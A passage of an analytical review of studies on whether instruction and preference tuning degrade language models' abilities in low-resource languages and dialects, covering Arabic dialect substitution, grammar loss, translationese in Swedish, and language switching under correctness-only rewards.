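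Their list of the best models includes six matched pairs. Each cell gives the base model's average score first, then the tuned model's.

| Model | Spanish | Catalan | Basque | Galician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.2 → 61.7 | 59.6 → 57.3 | 53.8 → 54.1 | 48.6 → 46.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 → 59.0 | 56.5 → 57.0 | 46.9 → 49.9 | 44.9 → 45.1 |
| Salamandra 7B | 52.2 → 51.4 | 54.1 → 53.2 | 45.8 → 46.2 | 39.9 → 41.7 |
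| Gemma 2 2B | 51.6 → 54.9 | 50.2 → 48.3 | 39.8 → 50.3 | 39.3 → 39.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 52.6 → 54.4 | 47.9 → 45.1 | 38.1 → 39.0 | 38.8 → 39.3 |
| Salamandra 2B | 46.6 → 43.8 | 41.1 → 43.3 | 39.3 → 38.6 | 35.0 → 34.5 |

Basque scores improved in five of the six pairs, though often by very little. The gap between Spanish and Basque widened in three pairs and narrowed in the other three. The strongest evidence for a loss is in Catalan, where scores fell in four pairs, and Spanish scores rose in three of those four.

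I wouldn't read much into the smaller changes. Grandury and colleagues ran each test once, and each language has its own set of tasks. More than half of the tasks are multiple-choice questions scored by probability, which can miss a decline in writing ability. The leaderboard doesn't include English, so it can't show whether tuning widened the gap between English and Basque, though it may well have.

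### Grammar in 101 languages

In the broadest comparison of base and tuned models, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) found a loss after tuning. They tested six model families on pairs of sentences that differ only in agreement, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

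The table averages the largest model in each family. The last column divides the drop by how far the base model was above 50%.

| Web text in the language | Examples | Base | Tuned | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion tokens | English, Russian | 97.9% | 94.5% | 7% |
| 1 to 100 billion | Dutch, Turkish | 93.9% | 89.9% | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | Gujarati, Welsh | 83.2% | 79.0% | 13% |
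| Up to 10 million | Abkhaz, Nheengatu | 65.3% | 62.5% | 18% |

Chen and Jumelet conclude that low-resource languages lose the most. The last column supports this, but in percentage points the bottom group lost the least. Its scores had less room to fall because the base models were already not far above chance. This group of 36 languages includes both living ones, such as Nheengatu, an Indigenous language of the Amazon, and extinct ones, such as Gothic.

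For Gemma 4 31B, Chen and Jumelet also found that 8.0% of the base model's correct answers turned wrong after tuning in the best-resourced group, compared with 25.4% in the lowest. Some of this difference must come from luck, because a model near chance gets many pairs right by accident and won't always get them right again. Gemma 4's overall accuracy fell by similar amounts in the two groups, 7.1 and 7.5 points. When they compared pairs on which the base model had been equally confident, the odds of losing a correct answer were still 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the lowest group, depending on the family. Luck is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference, though a model's confidence may be less informative in a language it handles poorly.

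A bigger concern is that the base models scored plain sentences, while the tuned models scored the same sentences inside their chat template, the markers that normally surround a conversation. An isolated sentence is unusual there, which alone could lower accuracy. When the models were asked which of two sentences was correct, the averages were almost equal, at 70.1% for base models and 69.6% for tuned ones. But that test favors tuned models, which have more practice answering questions. The real loss could therefore be smaller than the table suggests, or the second test could be hiding it.

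The loss also varied widely between model families. TinyAya, a small model designed for many languages, lost 1.4% of its above-chance accuracy on average, while Gemma 4 31B lost 30.9%. Their developers haven't disclosed enough about the tuning to explain the difference. None of the comparisons separates SFT from preference tuning, and agreement is only one part of grammar. Even so, this is the best available evidence that tuned models can be worse than their base versions in languages with very little text.

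### What a high score in Yoruba or Swahili leaves open

For many African languages, a small base model has hardly any skill to lose. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) tested the base version of Llama 3.2 1B on translation in 31 of them. It averaged 2.27 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, and could barely translate Fula, Wolof or Kikongo. Further training on African-language data improved the results a great deal, but this wasn't preference tuning. Text in these languages is also very scarce. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Yoruba makes up 0.0009% of a large 2025 web crawl, while English makes up 43.37%, about 48,000 times as much.

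Newer models have improved overall in low-resource languages, despite any losses from tuning. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, shows average translation scores in these languages rising from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases, with the best recent frontier models reaching about 0.74. High-resource languages now average 0.85.

A tuned model can outperform its predecessor in a language and still do worse than its own base model. Suppose last year's finished model answered 60% of a set of Yoruba questions correctly and this year's answers 85%. If this year's base model could have answered 90% with suitable examples, tuning lowered the score by five points. Detecting this loss requires access to the base model, which developers of the leading closed models don't normally release.

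A multiple-choice score wouldn't show, for example, that a model had stopped writing the tone marks that distinguish otherwise identically spelled Yoruba words.

Scores can also reflect mistakes in the test. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a test that leading models had nearly mastered in English. As expected, Swahili and Telugu were among the worst languages, but GPT-5 also scored 17.6% lower in French, which has plenty of data. The paper traces such distortions to translation errors and details of the evaluation. Comparing a base model with its tuned version on the same questions partly avoids this problem, because the same mistakes affect both.

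Finally, a model may solve a problem without answering in the language the user asked for. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) found that the released Qwen3 models could solve problems in several languages but seldom answered in the requested one. When asked for Russian, the 4-billion-parameter model used it in 99.2% of its samples, while the 8-billion-parameter model did so in only 34.6%. The problem also occurred in Swahili, Tamil and Urdu. A test that checked only the final number would have missed it.

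*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes a similar risk in a model for English and eight Indian languages. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train two versions from the same SFT model. One was rewarded for skills such as mathematics and tool use, while the other was also rewarded for following instructions in Indian languages and for using the right language. The paper warns that a model's benchmark scores can rise while it gets worse at replying in the user's language.

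## Do tuned models replace a variety with its better-known relative?

A reply can be in the right language but the wrong variety, like the standard Arabic answer to the Darija question from Casablanca. A program that checks for Arabic will pass such an answer, and a rater who can't read Arabic probably will too. So if the claim about preference tuning is right, tuned models should often replace a variety with its better-known relative, and their base models should do so less.

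The main test of this substitution is AL-QASIDA, Robinson and colleagues' study of eight Arabic dialects. They point out that varieties of Arabic can be very different. The standard, Egyptian and Jordanian translations of "I didn't see that glass of water" have no word in common. People learn standard Arabic at school, so someone with little schooling may struggle to read a reply written in it.

One of the researchers tried chatting with GPT-4o in Egyptian Arabic and needed 14 turns to get a satisfactory answer. When first asked for Egyptian, the model wrote three Egyptian words and switched back to standard Arabic. Four turns later, it wrote entirely in standard Arabic that the conversation would be in Egyptian from then on.

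### How AL-QASIDA scores a dialect

Robinson and colleagues tested nine models on the Arabic dialects of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Palestine, Sudan, Egypt, Algeria and Morocco. Six of the models were the base and tuned versions of Command R, Command R+ and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The other three were GPT-4o and two models specialized for Arabic, AceGPT and SILMA.

In one test, the user writes in a dialect and the model should answer in the same dialect. The researchers inserted tweets, song lyrics, encyclopedia text and everyday travel phrases into instructions such as "Write a story beginning with this line". Native speakers had translated the instructions into their own dialects. In a second test, the user asks in English for an answer in a named dialect.

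The score for an answer *y* multiplies the outputs of two classifiers:

$$\text{score}(y) = \text{dialectness}(y) \times P(\text{right country} \mid y)$$

Dialectness runs from 0 for pure standard Arabic to 1 for pure dialect of any kind. The other classifier estimates which country's Arabic the text resembles, but it doesn't distinguish dialect from standard Arabic. The score is the product of the two, so an answer with a dialectness of 0.8 and a 50% chance of being Moroccan scores 40%. An answer in standard Arabic scores close to zero, whichever country it is matched to.

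A perfect answer may still score badly, because some sentences are equally natural in Syria, Jordan and Palestine. If the classifier divides its probability evenly among the three, a flawless Syrian answer gets at most 33%. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which 66% of such a classifier's apparent errors weren't errors. They also report a regional score that adds up the probabilities of neighboring countries. The gap between a base model's score and its tuned version's score is therefore more informative than either score alone.

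### Command lost dialect, and Llama didn't

When users wrote in dialect, the base version of Command R+ and both versions of Llama 3.1 did best, followed by the base version of Command R. The tuned Command models, GPT-4o and AceGPT did worse, and SILMA came last even though it led a public leaderboard for Arabic models at the time. Almost all the scores were below 50%. In the hardest dialects no model exceeded 20% on any kind of text, and most models fell short of that even in Egyptian and Moroccan.

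On the benchmark by Marchisio and colleagues, tuning had made the same Command models much better at replying in the user's language. But that benchmark doesn't distinguish between varieties of Arabic, so a developer who relied on it would have seen only an improvement, while the models were getting worse at matching the user's dialect.

Llama 3.1 shows that tuning doesn't always have this effect. The tuned version did about as well as its base model and reached the highest average dialectness of any model, 61.4% on Egyptian tweets. Nobody can tell what Meta did differently from Cohere, the developer of Command, because the comparison covers only three pairs of models and no experiment varied the tuning data.

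The tuned Llama model failed completely, however, when asked in English for a particular dialect. This suggests that it did well in the first test by following the user's wording, not because it could produce a dialect by name. AceGPT also failed the English test. Only GPT-4o scored above 13%, and it did so in just half of the dialects. The base models couldn't do the task at all, so this test can't show whether tuning caused a loss.

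Most failures were in standard Arabic rather than another dialect. Dialectness correlated with the overall score at 0.91 when the prompt was in dialect and 0.99 when it was in English. Some correlation is inevitable because dialectness is a factor in the overall score. But if models had often answered Moroccans in fluent Syrian, many answers would have scored high on dialectness and low overall, which would have weakened the correlation. Robinson and colleagues also read the answers and found that models usually wrote pure standard Arabic and occasionally gave a more dialectal reply, for no reason obvious from the prompt.

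### Did the base models just copy the prompt?

Copying can't fully explain Command's result, because the automatic score excludes repeats of the prompt. But near-copies might still be counted. Some of the instructions ask for a paraphrase or a rewrite, and an Egyptian sentence with a couple of words changed would still look very Egyptian. A base model could also add another line to the song instead of following the instruction.

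The human ratings are harder to interpret because the copies were left in, and the rating guide didn't necessarily require lower dialect scores for copied text. Two native speakers of Egyptian Arabic and one of Syrian Arabic rated answers to 50 prompts per model. They found the base version of Command R+ more faithful to the dialect than the tuned version, but less fluent and worse at fulfilling requests.

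Under the rating guide, an answer that only copied the prompt should get 2 out of 5 for fluency, and one that mixed copied and new text should get 3. The base model's low fluency score therefore doesn't mean that it wrote bad Egyptian Arabic. The top rating required text indistinguishable from native Arabic, so a tuned model could earn it with flawless standard Arabic. The ratings show that tuning made the answers more useful, but not which version writes better Egyptian. To determine that, speakers would have to compare only the answers from each model that were new text in dialect.

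Robinson and colleagues conclude that models can write dialect without a noticeable drop in fluency, because answers that were more dialectal didn't get significantly lower fluency ratings. But tuned models wrote so little convincing dialect that the researchers might have missed a moderate drop.

### Reading a dialect and writing it

The tuned models seemed better at understanding dialect than at writing it. They scored higher when translating from dialect into English than from English into dialect. This comparison slightly understates their ability to write dialect, because the score measures overlap with a reference translation, and a correct translation is more likely to differ from the reference when the dialect has no standard spelling.

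The human ratings are better evidence for the gap. The speakers found that tuned models usually did what a dialect prompt asked and kept the meaning when translating, but their answers were mostly not in the right dialect. A model could hardly follow instructions in Egyptian without understanding a fair amount of it.

The models translated poorly between standard Arabic and dialect. As a baseline, Robinson and colleagues scored the original sentence as if it were its own translation, and the models often did worse than this and at best barely better. A model that can write dialect well but tends not to should do better when explicitly asked to convert a sentence into dialect. Either the models lack some of the skill, or the score penalises legitimate spellings. The researchers didn't include base models in the translation tests, so these results can't show whether any missing skill was lost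 during tuning.

The tuned Command R+ did better in both tests, and on every kind of text, when it was given five worked examples, which the researchers had translated from those used by Marchisio and colleagues. This improvement makes it less likely that Command R+ had lost its dialects completely. But the researchers didn't report giving the base model the same examples, so we don't know whether they closed the gap between the two models.

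When the tuned versions of Command R+, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were prompted in dialect, the choice of dialect accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores and the choice of model for about 4%. The differences between dialects could reflect how much text is available in each, or a classifier that recognises some dialects better than others. Prompts with few dialect features hardly ever got a dialectal answer, while strongly dialectal prompts got answers ranging from pure dialect to pure standard language.

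### Was the preference there before tuning?

If tuning only amplifies what a model already does, as the theory implies, a model that overuses standard Arabic after tuning should have had some tendency to use it before. Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) measured such preferences in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* by comparing the length-adjusted probabilities that five models gave to equivalent sentences.

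The first test compared standard Arabic with the dialects of three Egyptian cities. Four of the five models most often gave the standard sentence the highest probability. The exception was NileChat, whose developers had further pretrained it on Egyptian text and then tuned it on instructions in Egyptian and English.

The same thing happened within Egypt. Eida and colleagues took sentences in Sa'idi, a widely spoken but stigmatised dialect, and replaced Sa'idi features with their equivalents in the prestigious Cairo dialect. They usually changed only one feature, such as the future-tense prefix. A third version had a meaningless form in the same place. The table shows how often each version was the most probable of the three, across 134 sets. The Sa'idi figures are calculated by subtracting the other two from the total.

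| Models | Cairo form | Sa'idi form | Meaningless form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasmine, Jais 1, Jais 2, NileChat | about 80% | about 18% | about 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 50% | about 39% | about 11% |

The rest of each sentence was still Sa'idi, so the context should have favored the Sa'idi form. The models recognized Sa'idi as Arabic. When the Cairo form came first, the Sa'idi form ranked above the meaningless one about 90% of the time.

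Jasmine is the most useful of the five models for working out where the preference comes from, because it's the only one that Eida and colleagues identify as not tuned to follow instructions. It was trained on both standard Arabic and dialectal tweets, and it still preferred standard Arabic to Egyptian and Cairo forms to Sa'idi ones. So a preference for prestigious varieties can come from pretraining alone. But Jasmine has only 350 million parameters, and the study doesn't compare any model with its own base version. The study supports the idea that tuning could amplify the preference, but it doesn't show that tuning did so in any of the models.

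Scoring how probable a sentence is also differs from generating one in reply to a prompt. Command R+'s base model answered prompts in the user's dialect, while Eida and colleagues scored sentences in isolation. A base model could assign higher probability to standard Arabic in general and still continue an Egyptian conversation in Egyptian. If tuning makes a model less sensitive to the style of the prompt, it could then reply in standard Arabic more often. This would explain both sets of results, but it is a guess until someone runs both tests on the same base and tuned models.

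A second experiment by Eida and colleagues suggests that a strong preference may do little harm to understanding. They changed a single feature in multiple-choice questions and compared three models' accuracy. Across three question sets, accuracy ranged from 1.7 points lower with Sa'idi features than with Cairo features to 0.1 points higher. With two or more features changed, it dropped by 0.8 to 3.9 points. A question written fully in Sa'idi could be harder.

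They also report a much larger effect on one question set, where NileChat missed about 35% of the questions it had answered correctly with Cairo features when those features were switched to Sa'idi ones. The reverse switch made it miss 32% of the questions it had answered correctly in Sa'idi. Most of the apparent damage is therefore instability, since NileChat often changed its answer when the wording changed in either direction.

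### An effect of spelling?

Spelling could tilt answers towards standard Arabic even if a model were slightly more likely to use dialect. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (Sallouh, Popovič and Färber, 2026) lists the more regular spelling of standard Arabic among the possible causes. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of starting its answer with a dialect word that has three equally common spellings, and a 40% chance of starting with the standard word, which has one. Each dialect spelling then has a 20% chance, so if the software always picks the most likely option, the answer will always start in standard Arabic.

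Random sampling reduces the problem but may not remove it. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, the answer starts in standard Arabic 57% of the time. The first words can influence the rest, as Elozeiri and colleagues found when they steered ALLaM into dialect. But GPT-4o's three words of Egyptian weren't enough to keep it in Egyptian.

Irregular spelling can't be the whole explanation. NileChat favored Egyptian over standard Arabic despite it, presumably because the model was trained on so much more Egyptian. Irregular spelling also doesn't readily explain why the two versions of Command R+ differ, unless tuning concentrated more of the model's probability on its most likely wording.

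### No sign of standard Arabic as a hidden intermediary

Another possibility is that models convert dialect into something like standard Arabic internally and then answer in that form. Sallouh and colleagues looked for this in five models, using the same travel phrases in standard Arabic and the dialects of 25 cities. They compared each token's internal representation with those of the matching tokens in the other varieties. If models were making this conversion, their representations of dialect text should be more similar to those of standard Arabic than to those of other dialects.

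They found no such pull, and no variety attracted much more than an even share of one in 26. In BLOOM and mGPT, the two models they studied in most detail, a token resembled the competing variety more than its own in about 30% of comparisons, and this share barely changed from layer to layer. The same method gave a peak in the middle layers when applied to clearly separate languages, so it can detect such an effect.

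The models' representations of the dialects overlapped a great deal but remained partly distinct. When the researchers sorted the representations into groups, the groups matched the true varieties only loosely, scoring about 0.1 for mGPT and 0.2 for BLOOM on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A simple classifier trained on the representations could still identify the dialect more often than chance.

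This makes it more likely that the preference arises when the model selects its output words, rather than because its internal representations have lost the dialect. It doesn't show whether pretraining, SFT or RLHF caused the preference, since the study included no pairs of base and tuned models. It is also of limited use for explaining AL-QASIDA's results, because the only model in both studies is the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which was among the best at keeping the user's dialect. Examining a model that drifts badly, such as the tuned Command R+, would be more revealing.

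Overlap between varieties might still cause problems even if neither dominates. Sallouh and colleagues cite work by Elshabrawy and colleagues in which separating the dialects from standard Arabic during fine-tuning improved a model's writing in dialect. This fits the theory of forgetting, which suggests that training on standard Arabic may disturb Darija more than training on English does, but the work didn't compare a model before and after preference tuning.

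### Did raters cause it?

AL-QASIDA gives some evidence for the first link in the claim, that the base model has the skill, and for the outcome that the fourth link predicts, but none about raters. Robinson and colleagues suspect the training data instead. They write that existing human-labelled data is typically in standard Arabic and that newly collected data often has an official tone, which in Arabic means the standard variety. A model that imitated such answers in SFT would drift toward standard Arabic even without preference comparisons.

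Machine translation could have the same effect, since systems that translate into "Arabic" normally produce the standard variety. The finished Command models may have learned from translated data like that used in Marchisio and colleagues' experiment, but the models' dialect scores don't show whether they did. Robinson and colleagues compared base models with finished ones and did not test any version after SFT but before preference tuning.

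Preferences could also favor the dialect. Gollapalli, Hakam and colleagues (2026), in *NUS-IDS at AMIYA/VarDial 2026*, trained a classifier to recognize Arabic dialects, applied it to answers from large models, and used its predictions to build preference data for reinforcement learning. Because these preferences come from a classifier trained to tell dialects apart, they run opposite to the claimed bias. A developer could check for that bias by running a similar classifier on existing preference data and counting how often standard Arabic was preferred over dialect when the user had written in dialect.

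### Pairs outside Arabic

Arabic is unusual because speakers of every dialect share a prestigious written standard that is nobody's first language. Results for Arabic may not carry over to pairs such as Cantonese and Mandarin or Belarusian and Russian.

Galician is a partial exception, since Grandury and colleagues compared base and tuned models in it. But their scores can't show whether a model asked for Galician would write something closer to Portuguese or Spanish. Samuel and colleagues tested Norwegian only in Bokmål, the more common of its two written forms. Mistral's chat model answered a prompt in Danish, but nobody gave the base model the same prompt.

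Nynorsk, the less common form of Norwegian, would be a useful test because, unlike Darija, it has an official spelling. If a tuned model answered Nynorsk prompts in Bokmål, the more common form, and its base model didn't, irregular spelling couldn't be the reason. Swiss German has no official spelling, so the same experiment with it would be closer to the Arabic one. Comparing the Nynorsk and Swiss German results would help show how much of the drift towards standard Arabic comes from spelling.

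## Which stage of training does the damage?

The finished Command R+ writes less dialect than its base model, but we can't tell from comparing the two which stage of training is responsible. Besides SFT and preference tuning, many developers use reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a math problem. Several teams have tested these methods separately on the same models. SFT mostly did more harm than preference tuning, and the most complete switch away from a language came from training with a reward that was not based on preferences.

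### Further training in law and medicine

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) took seven instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 80 billion parameters and trained them further on a roughly even mix of general-purpose data and legal or medical material. They trained one copy of each model with SFT on 60,000 examples, another with DPO on 126,000 preference pairs, and a third with SFT followed by DPO.

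They report each result as a relative change from the model they started with:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{score before}} \times 100\%$$

Relative change puts very different tests on one scale, but it doesn't show the starting score. A fall from 80% correct to 56.5% and a fall from 20% to 14.1% are both about −29.4%.

The largest multilingual drop was in the Llama models after SFT on legal data. DPO lowered the multilingual score by about 9% in the moderate cases, and the Gemma models hardly changed. The score combines school mathematics in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, with reading questions in six, including Arabic and Hindi. The problem may not show up at all on other tests. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 16.4% lower on the multilingual tests but 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro,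 a broad test of knowledge in English.

Since SFT also made some models worse at mathematics in English, part of the multilingual drop could come from weaker mathematics. This probably isn't the full explanation, because SFT lowered the Gemma models' scores on knowledge and skills by 11.3%, mainly in mathematics and programming, yet their multilingual scores held up.

The main comparison between SFT and DPO isn't quite fair, because SFT used a learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) five times higher. Thede and colleagues therefore repeated it with the same learning rate, batch size, and amount and mix of data. Averaged over all abilities, capability loss was about 2.7% with DPO and about 12.7% with SFT. In a smaller trial on three models, it was about 4% with reinforcement learning using a legal reward model. These averages cover everything from reasoning to citation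 format, so they show that SFT does more damage in general but don't give a separate figure for languages.

DPO after SFT recovered part of the overall loss, but that doesn't mean the models recovered their Swahili. The recovery was clearest in their default behavior and in following instructions, where the Llama models went from 13.5% below their starting level to 1.7% below.

The preference pairs targeted domains such as case law and medical advice, not particular languages, so raters who approved of bad Swahili are an unlikely cause of DPO's 9% forgetting. It looks more like a side effect of training on other material. The choice of domain doesn't seem to be the cause either, because forgetting was no lower overall when the team replaced the legal data with Tülu 3, a general-purpose collection.

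### Translated answers or the model's own

CapTrack's SFT examples and preference pairs contained different texts, so the texts themselves could matter as much as the method. *CroCo* gets closer to separating the two. The researchers machine-translated 20,000 English instructions and answers into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They then trained two finished multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and the smaller aya-3B, in three ways:

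- SFT on the translated answers.
- SFT on the model's own best answer. The model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the highest-scoring one.
- DPO on the model's own answers, pairing the best of the 64 with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average.

The table shows the average change in points across English and the six other languages on tests of reading, knowledge, common sense and grammar. "Separate" means one training run per language, and "joint" means one run on all seven. The English runs used the untranslated answers.

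| Training | EuroLLM-9B, separate | EuroLLM-9B, joint | aya-3B, separate | aya-3B, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on translations | −3.1 | −6.3 | −4.9 | −7.5 |
| SFT on own best answers | −0.8 | 0.0 | −6.1 | −7.4 |
| DPO on own answers | +0.7 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

SFT on translations lowered the score in 27 of 28 combinations of model, language and type of run. DPO raised EuroLLM's score in 10 of its 14 combinations and never lowered it by more than 1.3 points. For aya-3B, DPO raised seven scores and lowered seven, all by small amounts.

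For EuroLLM, replacing the translations with the model's own answers removed most of the damage, which suggests that the translations caused it. The same change didn't help aya-3B at all, so something about the SFT itself must have hurt the smaller model. An obvious possible cause is the learning rate, which was 40 times higher than for DPO. SFT at a lower rate might have done much less harm. CapTrack's matched comparison is better evidence that the training method matters, although it didn't control the wording of the answers.

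Joint SFT also lowered scores in languages outside the training data. EuroLLM lost 12.1 points on a Norwegian test of common sense, though none of the training text was in Norwegian. Its Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish averages fell by 5.2 to 8.2 points. DPO raised all three averages by at most half a point.

The reward model was trained only on English preferences, so this preference tuning used no raters in the languages concerned, and it did no general harm. But the reward model was built on a multilingual model and picked the better answer 88.2% of the time across 23 languages. The result is therefore weak evidence about tuning with a reward model that does no better than guessing, as the older ones did in Bodo and Santali. It is also weak evidence about languages with little text, because all the languages in the table have a lot.

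### Correct Swedish that sounds translated

A benchmark of reading and knowledge can't detect a loss of natural wording. *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly* (Kunz, 2026) tested for this with pairs of Swedish sentences, one natural and one translationese. For example, *Låt oss ta en titt* is a word-for-word rendering of "Let us take a look", where a Swede would more likely say *Kom så kollar vi*. The pairs came from a popular book about English influence on Swedish. A model passed a pair if it gave the natural sentence the higher average probability per token.

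The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra Scandinavian pretraining and a 135-million-parameter model that Kunz trained further on Swedish text. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after SFT on machine-translated instructions. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| The model should prefer | 8B model | 135M model |
|---|---|---|
| Natural wording over translationese | 82.1% → 59.7% | 69.4% → 50.0% |
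| A real idiom over an altered one | 94.1% → 88.9% | 81.8% → 68.4% |
| The right word over a learner's mistake | 90.2% → 87.5% | 85.6% → 80.6% |
| An intact sentence over one with words missing or swapped | 98.6% → 98.2% | 95.8% → 93.9% |

The larger model lost about 70% of its advantage over guessing when choosing natural wording, but only about 1% when choosing intact sentences, so a grammar check alone would have found almost nothing wrong. The preference for natural wording dropped early in tuning, so stopping sooner wouldn't have saved much of it.

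The test sets were small, with 134 pairs for the larger model and 98 for the smaller one, but a net change of 30 pairs out of 134 is too large to be chance. Whether translation caused the change is less certain. Kunz suspects that instruction data also pushes models towards formal wording, whatever language it was first written in, and many of the natural sentences were colloquial. No run used instructions written by Swedes, which would have separated the two effects. For the smaller model, Kunz had asked the translating model to make the Swedish as natural as possible, and a check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese.

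The Norwegian judge experiment supports the view that translations cause the damage, since translated starting examples made the final model less fluent there too. When Samuel and colleagues compared translation systems, the largest one produced the most fluent model. The damage may therefore be greater for languages such as Hausa or Darija, which machine translation handles less well than Swedish or Norwegian.

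SFT doesn't always make a model forget other languages. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) trained models to translate between English and Javanese, Malay or Tagalog, then tested them on Indonesian, a closely related language left out of the training. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, little changed. With 120,000, the models began to worsen, especially at translating into Indonesian, and with 1.2 million the forgetting was severe. Smaller models forgot more than larger ones.

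This doesn't fit the early drop in Swedish, but the two losses are different. The translation models lost ability in a language that their training neglected. The Swedish models saw Swedish in every example and learned to imitate that kind of Swedish. Adding more translated Swedish might reduce the first kind of loss but worsen the second.

### A reward for correct answers only

Neither SFT nor preference data is necessary for a model to stop answering in a language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) translated GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into Korean, Ukrainian, Chinese, Thai and Japanese, and trained three small instruction-tuned models separately on each translation. As in the Norwegian experiment, each model learned from its own worked answers, but a program checked the final number instead of a judge scoring the whole answer. The reward did not depend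 on the language of the answer.

Training on the Ukrainian problems raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.9%, but the share of Ukrainian words in its answers fell to 0.3%. The paper gives the starting share as about 98% in one table and 83% in another. The lower figure fits better with the 16% of words that were in English at the start. Most of the decline in Ukrainian happened between about the 100th and 250th training steps, just as accuracy jumped.

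Qwen-2.5-1.5B was trained on the same problems with the same kind of reward, and 99.3% of its words were still Ukrainian after training. On MATH500, a harder test, the Ukrainian share fell by about ten percentage points to 82.8%. The model's accuracy on the school problems rose by only 4.9 percentage points.

The paper attributes the differences mainly to how much text each language has, with little drift in Chinese and Japanese, moderate drift in Korean, and collapse in Thai and Ukrainian. But Llama collapsed in Ukrainian and not in Thai, while Qwen collapsed in Thai and not in Ukrainian. Under the theory, the models' behavior before training may explain this, so the table shows it for both models, sorted by how much English they already used. The accuracy gap is how many points better each model did on the English versions of the problems before training.

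| Model and language | English words before | Accuracy gap before | Words in the requested language after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Ukrainian | 16.0% | 26 | 0.3% |
| Qwen, Thai | 9.4% | 37 | 8.3% |
| Llama, Chinese | 8.8% | 18 | 94.1% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 7.9% | 12 | 92.9% |
| Llama, Korean | 7.6% | 33 | 82.4% |
| Llama, Thai | 6.1% | 22 | 84.1% |
| Llama, Japanese | 2.8% | 24 | 96.4% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 1.5% | 38 | 95.8% |
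| Qwen, Korean | 1.2% | 35 | 94.3% |
| Qwen, Ukrainian | 0.7% | 39 | 99.3% |

The two collapses occurred in the two cases that started with the most English. Qwen's accuracy gap was largest in Ukrainian, so it had the most to gain there from switching to English, but it used almost no English that the reward could reinforce. The Greek study, where accuracy-only training left the reasoning in Greek, fits this pattern. Ten cases are too few to prove this, and the share of English words isn't the same as the share of English answers, since some of those words were labels such as "Step 1" in an otherwise Korean solution.

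The third model, OLMo2-1B, learned mostly from English text and collapsed in all five languages, including Chinese and Japanese. At the start, between 5% and 17% of its words were English, not much more than Llama's, but it solved 71% of the problems in English, 26% in Chinese and less than 8% in each of the other languages. After training on the Korean version, it solved 46.5%, and 14.3% of its words were Korean.

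### Why the switch went so far

The formula for the ideal optimum allows for much less drift toward English than Llama showed. Suppose 16% of Llama's original answers to Ukrainian problems were in English, 80% of those were right, and about 49% of its Ukrainian answers were right. Out of 100 answers, about 13 would be right and in English, and 41 would be right and in Ukrainian. Keeping only the right answers in their original proportions would raise the English share to about 24%, but it actually reached 97%.

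A likely reason is that the calculation treats each problem separately, while a model uses the same weights for all of them. If English works better on average, each success in English makes the model more likely to use English on the next problem, even one it could have solved in Ukrainian. In effect, English as a whole gets a higher score, as in the earlier example of a graded reward.

Other runs in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* support this account. On the Korean school problems, Qwen's answers remained 94% Korean after 2,000 steps. When the researchers added harder problems, Korean fell to 14.5% on the school problems and to 2.1% on MATH500, where accuracy rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. English presumably helps more when the problems are hard. The language switch learned in mathematics also spread to other subjects. On general-knowledge questions, 23.4% of the same model's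 words were Korean, compared with 71.6% without the harder problems.

Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.8 during Llama's Ukrainian training also made a difference. The model finished with 81.2% Ukrainian words and 65.6% accuracy. It sampled fewer English answers during training, so there were fewer for the reward to reinforce.

They also trained Qwen by SFT on Korean translations of worked solutions. About 97% of the words in its output were still Korean, even with the harder problems included, and accuracy on MATH500 reached 30.9%. SFT was therefore the safer method here for keeping the output in Korean, the opposite of the pattern in CapTrack and CroCo. Every example the model imitated during SFT was in Korean. The Swedish results give reason to expect that SFT made the Korean sound translated, but nobody checked.

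Larger models can also collapse. After training on Chinese and Korean, OLMo-2-7B wrote less than 1% of its words in those languages, while its accuracy rose by 34 and 58 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, that share stayed above 90% in both languages. These larger models weren't trained on Ukrainian or Thai, the languages in which the smaller multilingual models had collapsed.

### Paying the model to stay in Ukrainian

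The obvious remedy is to include the language in the reward. The researchers tried this on Llama with

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5 \times (\text{share of words in Ukrainian})$$

A right answer entirely in Ukrainian now earns 1.5 points, and a right answer in English earns 1. With the rough accuracies used above, Ukrainian answers average 0.99 points and English answers 0.80, so switching to English no longer raises the average score.

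In the trained model's answers, 81.6% of the words were Ukrainian instead of 0.3%, and accuracy was 62.5% instead of 70.9%. Two variants gave similar results. In one, the model received a fixed bonus if at least half of its words were Ukrainian. In the other, the researchers did not change the reward but discarded any answer that was at least half English and had the model try again. The second variant worked slightly better, with 88.0% Ukrainian words and 63.8% accuracy.

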